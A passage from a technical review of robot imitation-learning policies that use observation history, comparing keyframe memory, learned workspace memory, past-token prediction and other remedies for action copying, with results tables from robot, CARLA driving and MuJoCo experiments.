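The model, Gemini 3 Pro, takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer. In the recordings, every keyframe could be available as soon as the event happens, and a policy trained that way would expect its memories too early. BPP prevents this with latency masking, which hides recent keyframes during training. At time $t$, the policy sees only

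$$\mathcal{K}_t^{\Delta} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : k \le t-\Delta\}$$

where $\Delta$ is 3 seconds. In rollouts, it uses each keyframe as soon as the model has found it.

Mark and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of the range of histories in the training data. A robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee might miss the sugar several times, producing a sequence of frames unlike any demonstration. The keyframes would still show only the successful spoonfuls, as in the demonstrations.

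Keyframes also make copying harder. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so its previous action is 0.02 seconds old, but the keyframes it trains on are at least 3 seconds old. The policy therefore cannot use them to tell what the robot was doing a moment ago or how fast anything is moving now.

### Results on four robot tasks

Mark and colleagues tested BPP on a two-armed robot that needs memory for each of four tasks:

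- **Drawer Search:** find a key in one of six drawers and put it on the table. Keyframes show a newly opened drawer.
- **Marshmallows:** move two handfuls into a bowl, then press a button. The bowl already holds three marshmallows at the start of each test, so the robot cannot judge its progress by looking. Keyframes show a handful dropping into the bowl.
- **Mug Replacement:** take a mug out of a coffee machine and put in another. Keyframes show the robot picking up a mug.
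- **Stacking Puzzle:** sort three stacked pieces by color, then rebuild the stack in its original order. Keyframes show the robot picking up each of the first three pieces.

They compared it with a single-frame policy, a plain history policy that saw four or five evenly spaced past frames, and past-token prediction, which trains a history policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. The policies used the same type of network and action chunks of 50 steps.

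| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Search | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Mug Replacement | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Stacking Puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

BPP scored highest on every task. Its average was 22 percentage points above that of past-token prediction, a relative increase of nearly 70%.

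The average combines success rates on three tasks with Stacking Puzzle scores that include partial credit for each piece in the right place. BPP and past-token prediction each completed the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials. On the other three tasks, the average success rates are 53% for BPP, 25% for past-token prediction, 17% for the current-frame policy and 10% for plain history. The samples are also small. On Drawer Search, BPP succeeded in 6 of 18 trials and the current-frame policy in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

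The plain history policy failed in ways that resembled copying. On Marshmallows, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had succeeded. It seemed to replay a demonstration regardless of what the camera showed.

More data can produce the same improvement. Mark and colleagues used 200 demonstrations of Mug Replacement for the main comparison and collected 900 in all. Extra demonstrations at first made the plain history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched BPP. On this task, keyframes reduced the data needed to succeed but were not essential. They also shortened training compared with plain history. Training on Drawer Search took 12.8 hours with keyframes, 21.7 with plain history and 10.0 with only the current frame.

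### Learning a compact memory

BPP needs a large model to answer questions while the robot moves. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such models only during training, to teach a small network what to remember. The method has four steps.

1. **Find the events.** A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about frames sampled from each recording, such as whether the gripper is above the bowl. Nearby frames with a yes form a group, and the method keeps the middle one.
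2. **Mark what matters.** A second model points to named objects, such as the bowl in an event frame or the block that the robot should pick up now. The image features at those points form the salient set $S_t$. Features from past events stay in the set, while features of the current scene change with each frame.
3. **Train the memory.** An encoder reads every frame up to time $t$ and compresses them into one list of numbers, the workspace token. A decoder then has to reconstruct the salient set from the token alone.
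4. **Train the policy.** The encoder stays fixed while a diffusion policy learns to act from the latest two tokens and the robot's joint readings.

The decoder has $m=8$ slots because the salient set varies in size. Slot $j$ outputs predicted features $\hat{p}_j$ and a probability $\beta_j$ that the slot is in use. A matching algorithm pairs slots with members of the set at the lowest total cost, and training then minimizes

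$$\frac{\lambda_1}{|S_t|}\sum_{j\ \text{paired}}\lVert\hat{p}_j - p_{\sigma(j)}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}(\beta_j, y_j)$$

Here $p_{\sigma(j)}$ is the member paired with slot $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the slot has a partner and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy, CE, penalizes confident wrong probabilities, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms.

This loss contains no actions, so it does not directly train the encoder to store the previous action. The policy could still infer that action from two successive joint readings. The experiments classified failures as memory errors or control errors, which does not separate copying from other causes.

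Dashora and colleagues tested Workspace Models on three simulated tasks, with 100 trials each, and one real task, with 20 trials. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 92% of trials at putting exactly five cubes into a bowl where they disappear from view, 100% at opening the drawer in which another robot had hidden a cube, and 89% at lifting an unbalanced bar after a first attempt had shown where its weight lay. The real robot had to divide cubes equally between two boxes too tall to see into. Workspace Models averaged 91.5% over all four tasks, compared with 66.8% for a policy that used keyframes.

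The most efficient version of Workspace Models was also faster than the keyframe policy, taking 49 milliseconds to plan the next action chunk instead of about 200. A plain diffusion policy took 41 milliseconds.

Dashora and colleagues built their own keyframe policy with a much smaller vision-language model than BPP's, so the comparison doesn't measure BPP itself. In the drawer and bar tasks, all of the keyframe policy's failures were control errors, which better memory would not fix. For example, it chose the right drawer but narrowly missed the handle.

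Timing seems to cause part of the problem. A keyframe policy given exact event times in both training and testing still made mistakes. Randomly shifting the training times by a moderate amount improved it, but larger shifts made it worse again. A policy trained with the detector's noisy timing reached about 96% when given exact times in testing, so the detector's errors during rollouts probably caused many of the policy's failures. The workspace encoder's token changes gradually as an event unfolds, which avoids sudden changes of input.

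### The price of selective memory

Both methods need a person to decide in advance what is worth remembering, and the wording of the question matters. In the Marshmallows task, BPP prompts a model to judge whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl, but the prompt defines a drop as an open gripper above the bowl that was closed in the previous image. An empty gripper that opens over the bowl also fits this definition. Mark and colleagues report this mistake, in which the model counted an empty-handed drop as a handful and the robot pressed the button too soon.

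Workspace Models need similar preparation. For each task, the designer writes the question, names the objects to track and sets the maximum number of events. For the task with five cubes, the maximum was five, so the settings already contained part of the answer. On the real task, Dashora and colleagues also removed false detections near the start of the recordings.

Mistakes by the vision-language model cause only some of BPP's failures. When Mark and colleagues replaced the detected keyframes in Mug Replacement with the first frame of each trial, which shows where each mug started, success rose from 60% to 70%. They attribute most of BPP's failures to situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the key inside a drawer.

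Delay matters more when events follow each other quickly. In some Mug Replacement trials, the robot had to act on a grasp before the model had reported it. Driving would be much harder, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 40 to 70 metres in the 3 to 5 seconds that BPP waits for an answer. Workspace Models avoid this delay, but the encoder's computation grows with the square of the history's length.

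Selective memory also loses information that the designer did not think to keep. Dashora and colleagues varied what the workspace token had to reconstruct. In simulation, success averaged 94% with image features at the marked points, 84% with only the points' coordinates, and 64% with features averaged over the whole image. The whole-image version never succeeded at the five-cube task, perhaps because averaging blurred the positions of the cubes. Mark and colleagues suggest storing short clips instead of single frames, since one image may not show why a grasp failed. A clip would restore some information about motion, but a recent enough clip could also reveal the previous action.

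## The opposing view that policies should keep more of the past

Researchers who remove past-action information, upweight changepoints or restrict memory assume that a history policy relies too heavily on its last action. Torne and colleagues agree that older policies do this, but report that diffusion policies seemed to rely on past actions too little. They therefore train the policy to reproduce the actions it has already taken, which is the information that an adversary like that of Wen and colleagues is trained to erase.

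### A predictability ratio far below 1

The claim rests on the action predictability ratio, a small network's error in guessing the expert's next action divided by its error in guessing the policy's. If the error is 0.01 on the expert's runs and 0.20 on the policy's, the ratio is 0.05. The network receives one previous action in the paper's main text but 15 in the appendix. The difference matters because a single action cannot show whether a movement is speeding up or slowing down.

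Torne and colleagues measured the ratio on three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. Regression policies, which output one best guess at the action, had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. Diffusion policies with the same history had ratios far below 1, roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert's.

The ratio describes a policy's actions, which can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to how the policy uses its history. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A diffusion policy draws a random sample each time it plans, so it may choose left at one moment and right at the next. A regression policy averages the two, which smooths its actions, as one of Wen and colleagues' reviewers noted. This difference could put the two policies' ratios on opposite sides of 1.

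Failure can lower the ratio too. The diffusion policies with history almost never completed the RoboMimic tasks, and a robot that is failing may move erratically. Agarwal and colleagues saw similar behavior in a grasping task. Policies whose history was too short kept switching between stages of the task, and the jitter drove the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover.

The regression policies that scored above 1 did better with a long history than without one on all three tasks, so a ratio above 1 does not prove harmful copying either. A swap test like Lee's, which changes the past frames and keeps the current one, would measure more directly how much each policy depends on its history.

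One experiment by Torne and colleagues separates having access to past actions from using them. They gave diffusion policies the previous 16 actions as an explicit input, and the policies still performed poorly, so they either didn't use the actions or used them badly.

### Past-token prediction step by step

An ordinary diffusion policy learns to output a chunk of future actions. Past-token prediction extends the output backward, so that the policy also predicts the actions that led up to the present:

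$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi(o_{t-k:t})$$

$k$ is the length of the history and $h$ is how far ahead the policy plans. In the main experiments, the policy saw 16 observations and learned to output 32 actions, half of them in the future. The network can usually recover past actions from the frames and joint readings, but only if it attends to those inputs. Training it to predict past actions as well encourages it to do so.

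Training on long image sequences takes a lot of memory, so the method has three stages.

1. **Train the image encoder with a short history.** The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. It learns as part of a policy that sees two frames and predicts a long chunk of actions.
2. **Freeze the encoder and cache its output.** The designer runs every training image through it once and stores the results.
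3. **Train the policy head on long histories.** The head is the part of the network that produces actions. It reads the stored numbers, so training no longer processes the images again.

In simulation, the cached version matched the uncached one in 20% of the training time. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, adding the past-action target only while training the head worked as well as adding it throughout. Adding it only while training the encoder worked much worse.

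The robot can also use the predicted past to choose between plans. It samples several candidate sequences, compares the past part of each with the actions it really took, and executes the future part of the closest match:

$$\hat{a}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \sum_{\tau=t-k}^{t-1} \lVert \hat{a}_\tau - a_\tau \rVert^2$$

Torne and colleagues call this self-verification. Choosing from five samples instead of one raised success by about 5% on three hard tasks.

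The score depends only on the past, which limits what it can correct. For the car at the traffic light, one candidate might keep braking after the light turns green and another might pull away. Both can reconstruct the earlier braking perfectly, so the one that responds to the light would not score higher.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

Torne and colleagues tested policies on six simulated tasks, two of which they designed to require memory. In one memory task, a robot arm moves a block to the center of the workspace and then returns it to where it started. The other is a longer version of Square, a RoboMimic task in which the robot puts a square part on a peg. The table gives success rates in percent over three training runs. The short-history policies saw two frames, and even two can be enough for a policy to learn to copy its previous action.

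| Task | Diffusion, short history | Diffusion, long history | Diffusion, past-token prediction | Regression, short history | Regression, long history | Regression, past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Block return (memory) | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
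| Long Square (memory) | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Average | 49.5 | 16.5 | 80.7 | 31.3 | 64.8 | 67.8 |

For diffusion policies, a long history lowered success on every task. Adding past-token prediction raised success above its level with a shorter history on every task except Push-T. The predictability ratio rose toward the expert's as the policy learned to predict more of its past.

The regression results complicate the argument, because regression policies with a long history and no remedy nearly solved both memory tasks. Past-token prediction is therefore not a general requirement for memory, and it seems to repair something specific to these diffusion policies. It also didn't make the regression policies worse overall, although their ratio suggested that they already depended too much on past actions. If recoverable past actions were harmful in themselves, training a policy to recover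 them should have made it perform worse.

The real-robot tests covered four tasks that require memory:

- **Block switch:** move a block to the opposite side from where it started.
- **Two scoops:** transfer exactly two scoops to a target.
- **Mug replacement:** swap one mug for another without confusing the old and new ones.
- **Tape replacement:** do the same with rolls of tape, using two arms.

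With 50 to 200 demonstrations per task, past-token prediction averaged about 70% success, compared with 15% for the short-history policies. The plain history policies scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. On tape replacement, past-token prediction reached 80%, while the other two kinds of policy failed every time.

Policies with a short history handled objects well but chose the wrong mug or miscounted scoops. Those with a long history and no past-action target missed grasps and put objects down in the wrong place. Underuse of the past does not easily explain these handling errors, because a policy that ignored its history should have handled objects as well as a short-history one.

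### How badly plain history fails

Agarwal and colleagues trained close to 200 diffusion policies to find out when a long history does harm. They used five simulated tasks and trained policies for each on the amount of data a designer would typically collect, half that amount and double it. In the two memory tasks, the robot moves a block to the center, withdraws to a neutral position and then returns the block to the side it came from. It pushes the block in one task and grasps it in the other.

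| Task | Needs long memory? | Demonstrations | Longest history, in frames | Effect of a long history with half the usual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | No | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No loss |
| Square | No | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Lower success |
| Push-T | No | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Lower success |
| Grasp-and-return | Yes | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Higher success |
| Push-and-return | Yes | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Lower success |

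More data reduced the losses. With double the usual amount, the drop on Square was no longer statistically significant. On push-and-return, long histories became an advantage once the policy had the usual 48 demonstrations. Long histories did the least harm on tasks that involve grasping, where a robot can succeed despite an imprecise movement. In grasp-and-return, the policies typically gripped the brick a centimeter or more off center and still completed the task.

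To separate memory from handling, Agarwal and colleagues counted a run as completed manipulation if the block went to the center and back to either side. They then calculated

$$\text{contextual success} = \frac{\text{task success}}{\text{manipulation completion}}$$

In an invented example, a policy returns the block to one side or the other in 80 of 200 trials and picks the correct side in 76. Its task success is 38% (76 of 200), but its contextual success is 95% (76 of 80), where guessing would give about 50%. The long-history policies with little data showed this pattern on push-and-return. They usually remembered the correct side if they moved the block at all, and most of their failures came from poor pushing.

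The network's design also mattered. The best version kept each past frame's features separate and let the action-producing network attend to them individually, a method called cross-attention. A common alternative, joining all the features into one long vector, did about as well with short histories but worse with long ones when data were scarce. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used largely failed, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it and adjusted some settings to help it.

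Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this weak design explains the earlier reports of collapse. It can be only part of the explanation, because Torne and colleagues got the same transformer to learn from long histories by adding past-token prediction, which raised its score on Tool Hang from 0% to 75%.

The two papers are also harder to compare because Agarwal and colleagues' "naive" policies already predicted all their past actions, as the standard diffusion policy code does by default. Their main results therefore show that long histories often work when a policy has a suitable network, enough data and the past-action target, but don't show that a policy would do equally well without that target.

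Plain history also worked on a real robot. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the Marshmallows task from Mark and colleagues, whose plain history policy had succeeded in 25% of trials after training on 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues used 100 demonstrations and 92 frames of history, and all three network designs achieved high success rates over 20 trials each. The two studies used different robots and workspaces, so comparing them cannot show what caused the difference in results.

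Each simulated result comes from a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy in rollouts and reported the best, which biases the absolute success rates upward. Their error bars account for chance variation across the 200 test trials but not for variation between training runs. The broad trends across tasks and data sizes are more reliable than any one comparison.

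They suspect that long-history policies overfit when data are scarce. On Square with 50 demonstrations, however, longer histories lowered both training and held-out error while success fell, which suggests distribution shift, as Agarwal and colleagues also note. Held-out error can also rise without success falling. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, without history. Success generally held steady or kept improving long after the held-out loss began to rise.

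### Whether predicting past actions is what helps

Agarwal and colleagues removed the past-action target from their best network. With the usual amount of data, the target had helped long-history policies on Square and push-and-return. With half the data, where policies most needed help, it made little difference, and it had no consistent effect on short-history policies. Self-verification added almost nothing in their tests, raising success from 175 to 176 of 200 trials on Square and from 188 to 190 on Push-T. But those policies already had little room to improve, whereas Torne and colleagues had used harder tasks and policies with less training.

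Mark and colleagues propose an explanation for when past-token prediction should help. In their Stacking Puzzle, a policy must know which pieces it has already moved both to reconstruct its past movements and to choose the next piece. This fits the large gain from past-token prediction on that task. In Drawer Search, the robot pulls away from a drawer the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key. The policy can reconstruct that movement without knowing which happened, which fits past-token prediction's failure there.

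Past-token prediction can also make a policy remember irrelevant details. In one of Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot drops two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then presses a button. The task requires it to remember only how many lemons it has dropped. To reconstruct its past movements, it must also remember where each lemon lay, which varies between episodes. This was the only simulated task on which past-token prediction did worse than plain history.

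Training a policy's image encoder to extract the information the policy needs to remember can make the policy perform worse. In another simulation, the robot enters a fixed seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change, so the policy has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. Mark and colleagues trained the encoder to output this number. The encoder became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but the share of buttons pressed in the right order fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They attribute this to the narrow range of histories in the demonstrations. Whatever the reason, a policy can learn to extract the correct information from expert histories and still fail to extract it from its own.

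*Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested past-token prediction separately and also found less benefit than Torne and colleagues had. On Square, Tool Hang and Transport, the long-history version of the method still did worse than policies with little or no history. These long histories covered 120 steps, compared with 16 in the original experiments, so the remedy may work only for histories of moderate length.

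With enough varied data, the extra target may be unnecessary. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added several seconds of video memory to a large robot policy without any objective to discourage copying. The policy with memory matched the version without it on difficult handling tasks that didn't require memory, and did much better on tasks that required it. They credit the training data, which included human demonstrations of varying speed and quality, recordings of the policy's own rollouts, human corrections and internet video. Adding memory only in the final stage of training worked noticeably worse. That comparison supports training with memory early, but it does not separate the effect of the data's variety from that of its quantity.

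### Training on histories of different lengths

Agarwal and colleagues' remedy for scarce data is variable history training. A policy with a maximum history of $T_o$ frames sees only the latest $m$ frames in each training step, and $m$ changes from step to step. The policy predicts future actions as usual, and also some or all of the past actions within the shortened window. They tried two schedules for $m$.

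- **Random sprinkle** uses the full history with a probability of 80% and otherwise picks a shorter length at random. With a maximum of 20 frames, each shorter length appears in about 1% of training steps.
- **Progressive** starts with the shortest history and adds longer ones during the first half of training. It then switches to random sprinkle.

The short histories are meant to teach the policy to handle objects from recent frames, which the long-history policies had failed to do. With half the usual data, the method raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task. The long-history policies then did about as well as the best short-history ones. With the usual amount of data, the method maintained or improved performance.

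The best settings depended on how much data was available. When plain long histories did worse than short ones, the progressive schedule with only a few past actions to predict worked best. When plain long histories already worked, random sprinkle with all the past actions worked better. A designer can't tell which case applies without running policies, although the progressive version did no harm in the tests with the usual amount of data.

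Training on shortened windows resembles Bansal and colleagues' dropout and has the same theoretical gap, since a network could learn to behave well on short windows and badly on long ones. The results suggest that good behavior on short windows carries over to long ones. But they provide little evidence about copying, because most of the shortened windows still contain at least two frames.

### Deciding when to use the past

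Gao and colleagues let the policy use its history only at some moments. They train one policy with memory and one without, compare their prediction errors on held-out demonstrations, and label the moments where memory substantially reduces the error as needing it. A small network learns to predict these labels from the current image and joint readings, and its output turns the final policy's memory on or off. In a task where the robot has to remember the original color of a bin, memory was off 73% of the time.

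The weakness is the label, because on data with a strong copycat shortcut, history lowers held-out error by revealing the previous action, so the gate could turn memory on for the wrong reason. This did not happen on the RoboMimic tasks, where the two policies had similar errors, the gate was almost always off, and performance was competitive with that of policies without history.

*MOON* (2026) instead clears a navigation policy's history when an alarm signals that something has gone wrong. After going off course, the policy tends to keep going the same way, which looks like copying. But most of the harm from the history remained when it was replaced with copies of the current frame, or with random noise, of the same length. Noise holds no record of the previous action, so at least in these policies, much of the harm must come from something other than copying that action.

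Language-model agents, which work through tasks by calling software tools, can also repeat themselves whether or not they have a record of past calls. Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that recording a failed call in the transcript raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54, among four candidate actions. Most of the effect came from the wording of the call, whether or not the transcript marked it as a failure. Chen, Singh and colleagues' *DeLoop* (2026) found the reverse for completed calls in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The model immediately repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was present and in 48.8% when it was deleted. A long record can still lower performance over whole tasks. In Wan, Cao and colleagues' *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), the same model averaged 54.4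 points across eight environments with its full history and 64.9 with only the latest six rounds.

### The dispute over freezing the image encoder

Torne and colleagues treat freezing the encoder as a way to save time and memory without reducing performance. Mark and colleagues found that freezing hurt performance, while Agarwal and colleagues found that it often helped. The three experiments differed in several ways.

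| | Torne and colleagues | Mark and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the frozen encoder | Policy with two frames | Policy with the current frame only | Short-history policy |
| Policy also predicts past actions? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Action-producing network | Transformer | Transformer | Convolutional, with cross-attention |
| Reported effect of freezing | No loss, much faster training | Score fell from 55.5% to 43.5% | Better on most tasks, but not push-and-return |

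None of the three results is conclusive. In Torne and colleagues' speed test, the unfrozen version completed only limited training in two days, so its eventual performance is unknown. Mark and colleagues' result comes from the password task alone. Agarwal and colleagues had only one training run per result.

The source of the encoder may explain part of the conflict. A policy that receives only the current frame cannot determine which digit of the password comes next, so training it does little to make its encoder represent which button the robot is pressing. A long-history policy needs that detail from every past frame. An encoder from a policy with a slightly longer history might preserve more of the information needed for memory. Freezing the encoder also leaves fewer parameters to fit, which should help when demonstrations are scarce.

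Gao and colleagues agree with Mark and colleagues in principle, because a frozen encoder cannot adapt to long-term dependencies. They still used a frozen encoder in their longest test, in which the robot had to remember a color for up to 6,000 frames, and the policy succeeded 99% of the time. They took that encoder from the original version of the same task, so it had probably already learned to represent the colors.

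Agarwal and colleagues suspect that freezing the encoder and predicting past actions work better together than either does alone. If so, Mark and colleagues may have underrated past-token prediction in their real-robot tests, because they trained its encoder jointly on all past frames instead of freezing it.

One experiment could settle most of this by preparing the encoder in four ways:

- train it from scratch together with the long-history policy;
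- start from a short-history policy's encoder and keep training it;
- freeze that same encoder;
- freeze an encoder from a policy that saw only the current frame.

The second version matters because a frozen encoder also brings useful starting weights, and none of the three comparisons separates that benefit from the effect of freezing. Researchers would train each version with and without past-action prediction, on half and double the usual amount of data, for the password task, Square and push-and-return. That makes 48 combinations, and four training runs of each would produce 192 policies, about as many as Agarwal and colleagues trained. Every policy should train until it stops improving, and the researchers should fix the rule for choosing its final checkpoint before they see any rollouts.

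If freezing helps by keeping the encoder from overfitting to a few demonstrations, its advantage should shrink with more data. If freezing hurts because the encoder leaves out details the policy needs to remember, the current-frame encoder should still do worse on the password task with twice the data. If freezing and past-action prediction depend on each other, using both should raise success by more than the sum of their separate effects.

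## Reported gains in driving and control compared

Most papers test a new remedy on tasks of their own choosing, so nobody can rank the remedies by their reported gains. However, four of the older remedies share image-based tests, which are a CARLA driving benchmark and a set of MuJoCo tasks in which the policy receives rendered images instead of joint positions. The four are: the adversary that removes past-action information, history dropout, extra weight on changepoints (keyframe weighting) and residual prediction.

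### The simulator, the recordings and the benchmark

Codevilla and colleagues created both the driving recordings and the benchmark in 2019. They used an early version of CARLA with two small suburban towns, which have 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, and made all the recordings in the larger one. They collected more than 400 hours of driving and filtered it to create the 100-hour CARLA100 dataset. It has ten frames per second and covers four kinds of weather, with 30 to 70 other vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians in the town.

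The expert is a program that reads the position of every vehicle and pedestrian from the simulator. It drives at 35 kilometres per hour on straight roads and about 15 in turns, and it never changes lanes or overtakes. It slows when a pedestrian is within 15 metres and stops when one is within 5. Its actions are very smooth. Chuang and colleagues found that the squared change in action from one frame to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%.

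The benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes in each town and three levels of traffic: empty, regular and dense. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a significant collision. The number of drives depends on the weather:

| Condition | Kinds of weather | Drives per test |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 4 | 100 |
| Training town, new weather | 2 | 50 |
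| New town, training weather | 4 | 100 |

Running a red light does not end a drive, so a drive can count as successful even if the car runs several. Codevilla and colleagues' own model, trained on 10 hours of data, crossed 47% of traffic lights on red in the empty version of the training town.

### Dense traffic with and without a speed reading

In 2021, Wen and colleagues built every method on that model. They trained three policies per method and tested each policy three times on 100 drives in dense traffic. The table gives the number of successful drives, with standard deviations, and the number of collisions.

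| Policy | Successes, speed given | Successes, no speed | Collisions, speed given | Collisions, no speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| History | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 52.1 | 60.9 |
| Adversary | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 27.4 ± 4.1 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| History dropout | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 25.3 ± 5.4 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

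When the policies were given the speed, keyframe weighting completed ten more drives than the history policy but only matched the single-frame policy. Deleting the past frames would therefore have achieved the same success rate. Keyframe weighting did reduce collisions compared with the single-frame policy, and its results varied much less.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they only matched the single-frame policy's performance. They suggest that the test offered too little chance to show a benefit from memory, because the recordings come largely from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main thing missing from a single image. They call for a benchmark with heavier traffic and less predictable road users.

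Without a speed reading, the policy needs past frames to estimate how fast it is moving. In this version of the test, weighting beat both the history policy and the single-frame policy by a wide margin. The adversary and dropout stayed within three drives of the history policy, with or without the speed reading. The weighted policy with six past frames and no speed reading completed 36.8 drives, no more than the single-frame policy completed with a speed reading. Real cars have speedometers, so the results without speed are a better measure of how well a policy uses its history than of how much a remedy would help in practice.

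### Residual prediction in the same traffic

Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed from every policy. The results below are for the training town and its four kinds of weather. A timeout is a drive in which the car did not reach its goal in time.

| Policy | Successes, regular traffic | Successes, dense traffic | Collisions, dense | Timeouts, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 37.6 ± 6.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
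| History | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Adversary | 58.0 ± 8.0 | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| History dropout | 70.1 ± 4.0 | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 74.4 ± 7.3 | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 52.0 ± 2.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Residual prediction completed the most drives at both traffic levels, and in dense traffic it was the only remedy that reduced both collisions and timeouts. Dropout made the car stall less but crash more, so it gained almost nothing overall. Priming, tested in the same dense traffic in a separate paper, completed 49.3 drives, close to residual prediction's 52.0.

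With three trained policies per method, residual prediction leads the history policy by about four standard errors. It leads keyframe weighting by about 2.6, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. Weighting leads the history policy by only 1.4 standard errors. A control experiment with a larger network, in which both streams received the full history, provides stronger evidence for weighting: it raised successes from 23.7 to 38.7, with standard deviations of about 3. Chuang and colleagues do not report a policy that combines weighting with residual prediction.

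They also do not report results for residual prediction with speed as an input, so it is unclear whether it would beat a single-frame policy that is given speed. Without speed, residual prediction completed 52.0 drives, nine more than the single-frame policy completed with speed in 2021. But the plain history policy without speed also improved by about eight drives between the two papers, from 25.7 to 34.1, so a difference of nine between papers is weak evidence that residual prediction is better.

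The history policy also failed in different ways in the two papers. In the 2021 paper it crashed in about 61 drives and, by subtraction, ran out of time in about 13. In the 2022 paper it crashed in 30 and ran out of time in 36, so weighting appeared to work mainly by preventing collisions in the first paper and timeouts in the second. Codevilla and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between two copies of their model that differed only in their training seed. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. The kind of failure a remedy reduces is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

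### New weather and a new town

Chuang and colleagues also tested the policies in new weather and in the new town. They report counts of successful drives, which are easy to misread as percentages. In new weather, 19 of 50 drives (38%) succeeded.

The counts also appear to contain an error. Every drive ends in success, a collision or a timeout, so the three counts should add up to about 50 in new weather and 100 in the new town, but for several policies they do not. For dense traffic, the table compares the printed number of successes with the number left after subtracting the reported collisions and timeouts from the total.

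| Policy | New weather, printed | New weather, by subtraction | New town, printed | New town, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| History | 6.0 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Adversary | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| History dropout | 16.7 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Keyframe weighting | 13.7 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Residual prediction | 19.0 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 19.0 |

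The paper most likely printed the results for new weather and the new town in each other's columns for four policies. For residual prediction, swapping the two numbers gives exactly the values found by subtraction. For the single-frame policy, the history policy and keyframe weighting, swapping brings the totals close to 50 and 100. The counts for regular traffic show the same pattern.

The correction changes how well residual prediction appears to generalize. As printed, its success rate in dense traffic falls from 52% in training conditions to 38% in new weather and 26% in the new town. With the columns swapped, it is 51% in new weather and 19% in the new town, so new weather barely lowers the rate, while the new town cuts it by more than half. Codevilla and colleagues' results for their own model follow the corrected pattern, with 42% in training conditions, 47% in new weather and 23%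 in the new town.

Residual prediction has the highest count in both conditions whichever version is right, but the history policy's result changes more. The printed figure implies that it succeeds in 12% of drives in new weather. With the columns swapped, it succeeds in about 31%, roughly level with keyframe weighting and dropout, so weighting's apparent advantage in new weather almost disappears. In the new town, every policy fails in at least four out of five drives, so reducing copying does not solve the larger problem of driving somewhere unfamiliar.

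### Robot control from images

In the image-based MuJoCo tests, each policy receives a rendered picture of the robot, and policies that use history also receive one earlier picture. The table gives average reward and standard deviation. The residual prediction results come from Chuang and colleagues, and the rest come from Wen and colleagues' 2021 paper. Keyframe weighting uses the softmax function.

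| Task | Single-frame | History | Adversary | Dropout | Keyframe weighting | Residual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 601 ± 168 | 740 ± 35 | 735 ± 106 | 617 ± 111 | 951 ± 117 | 894 ± 38 |
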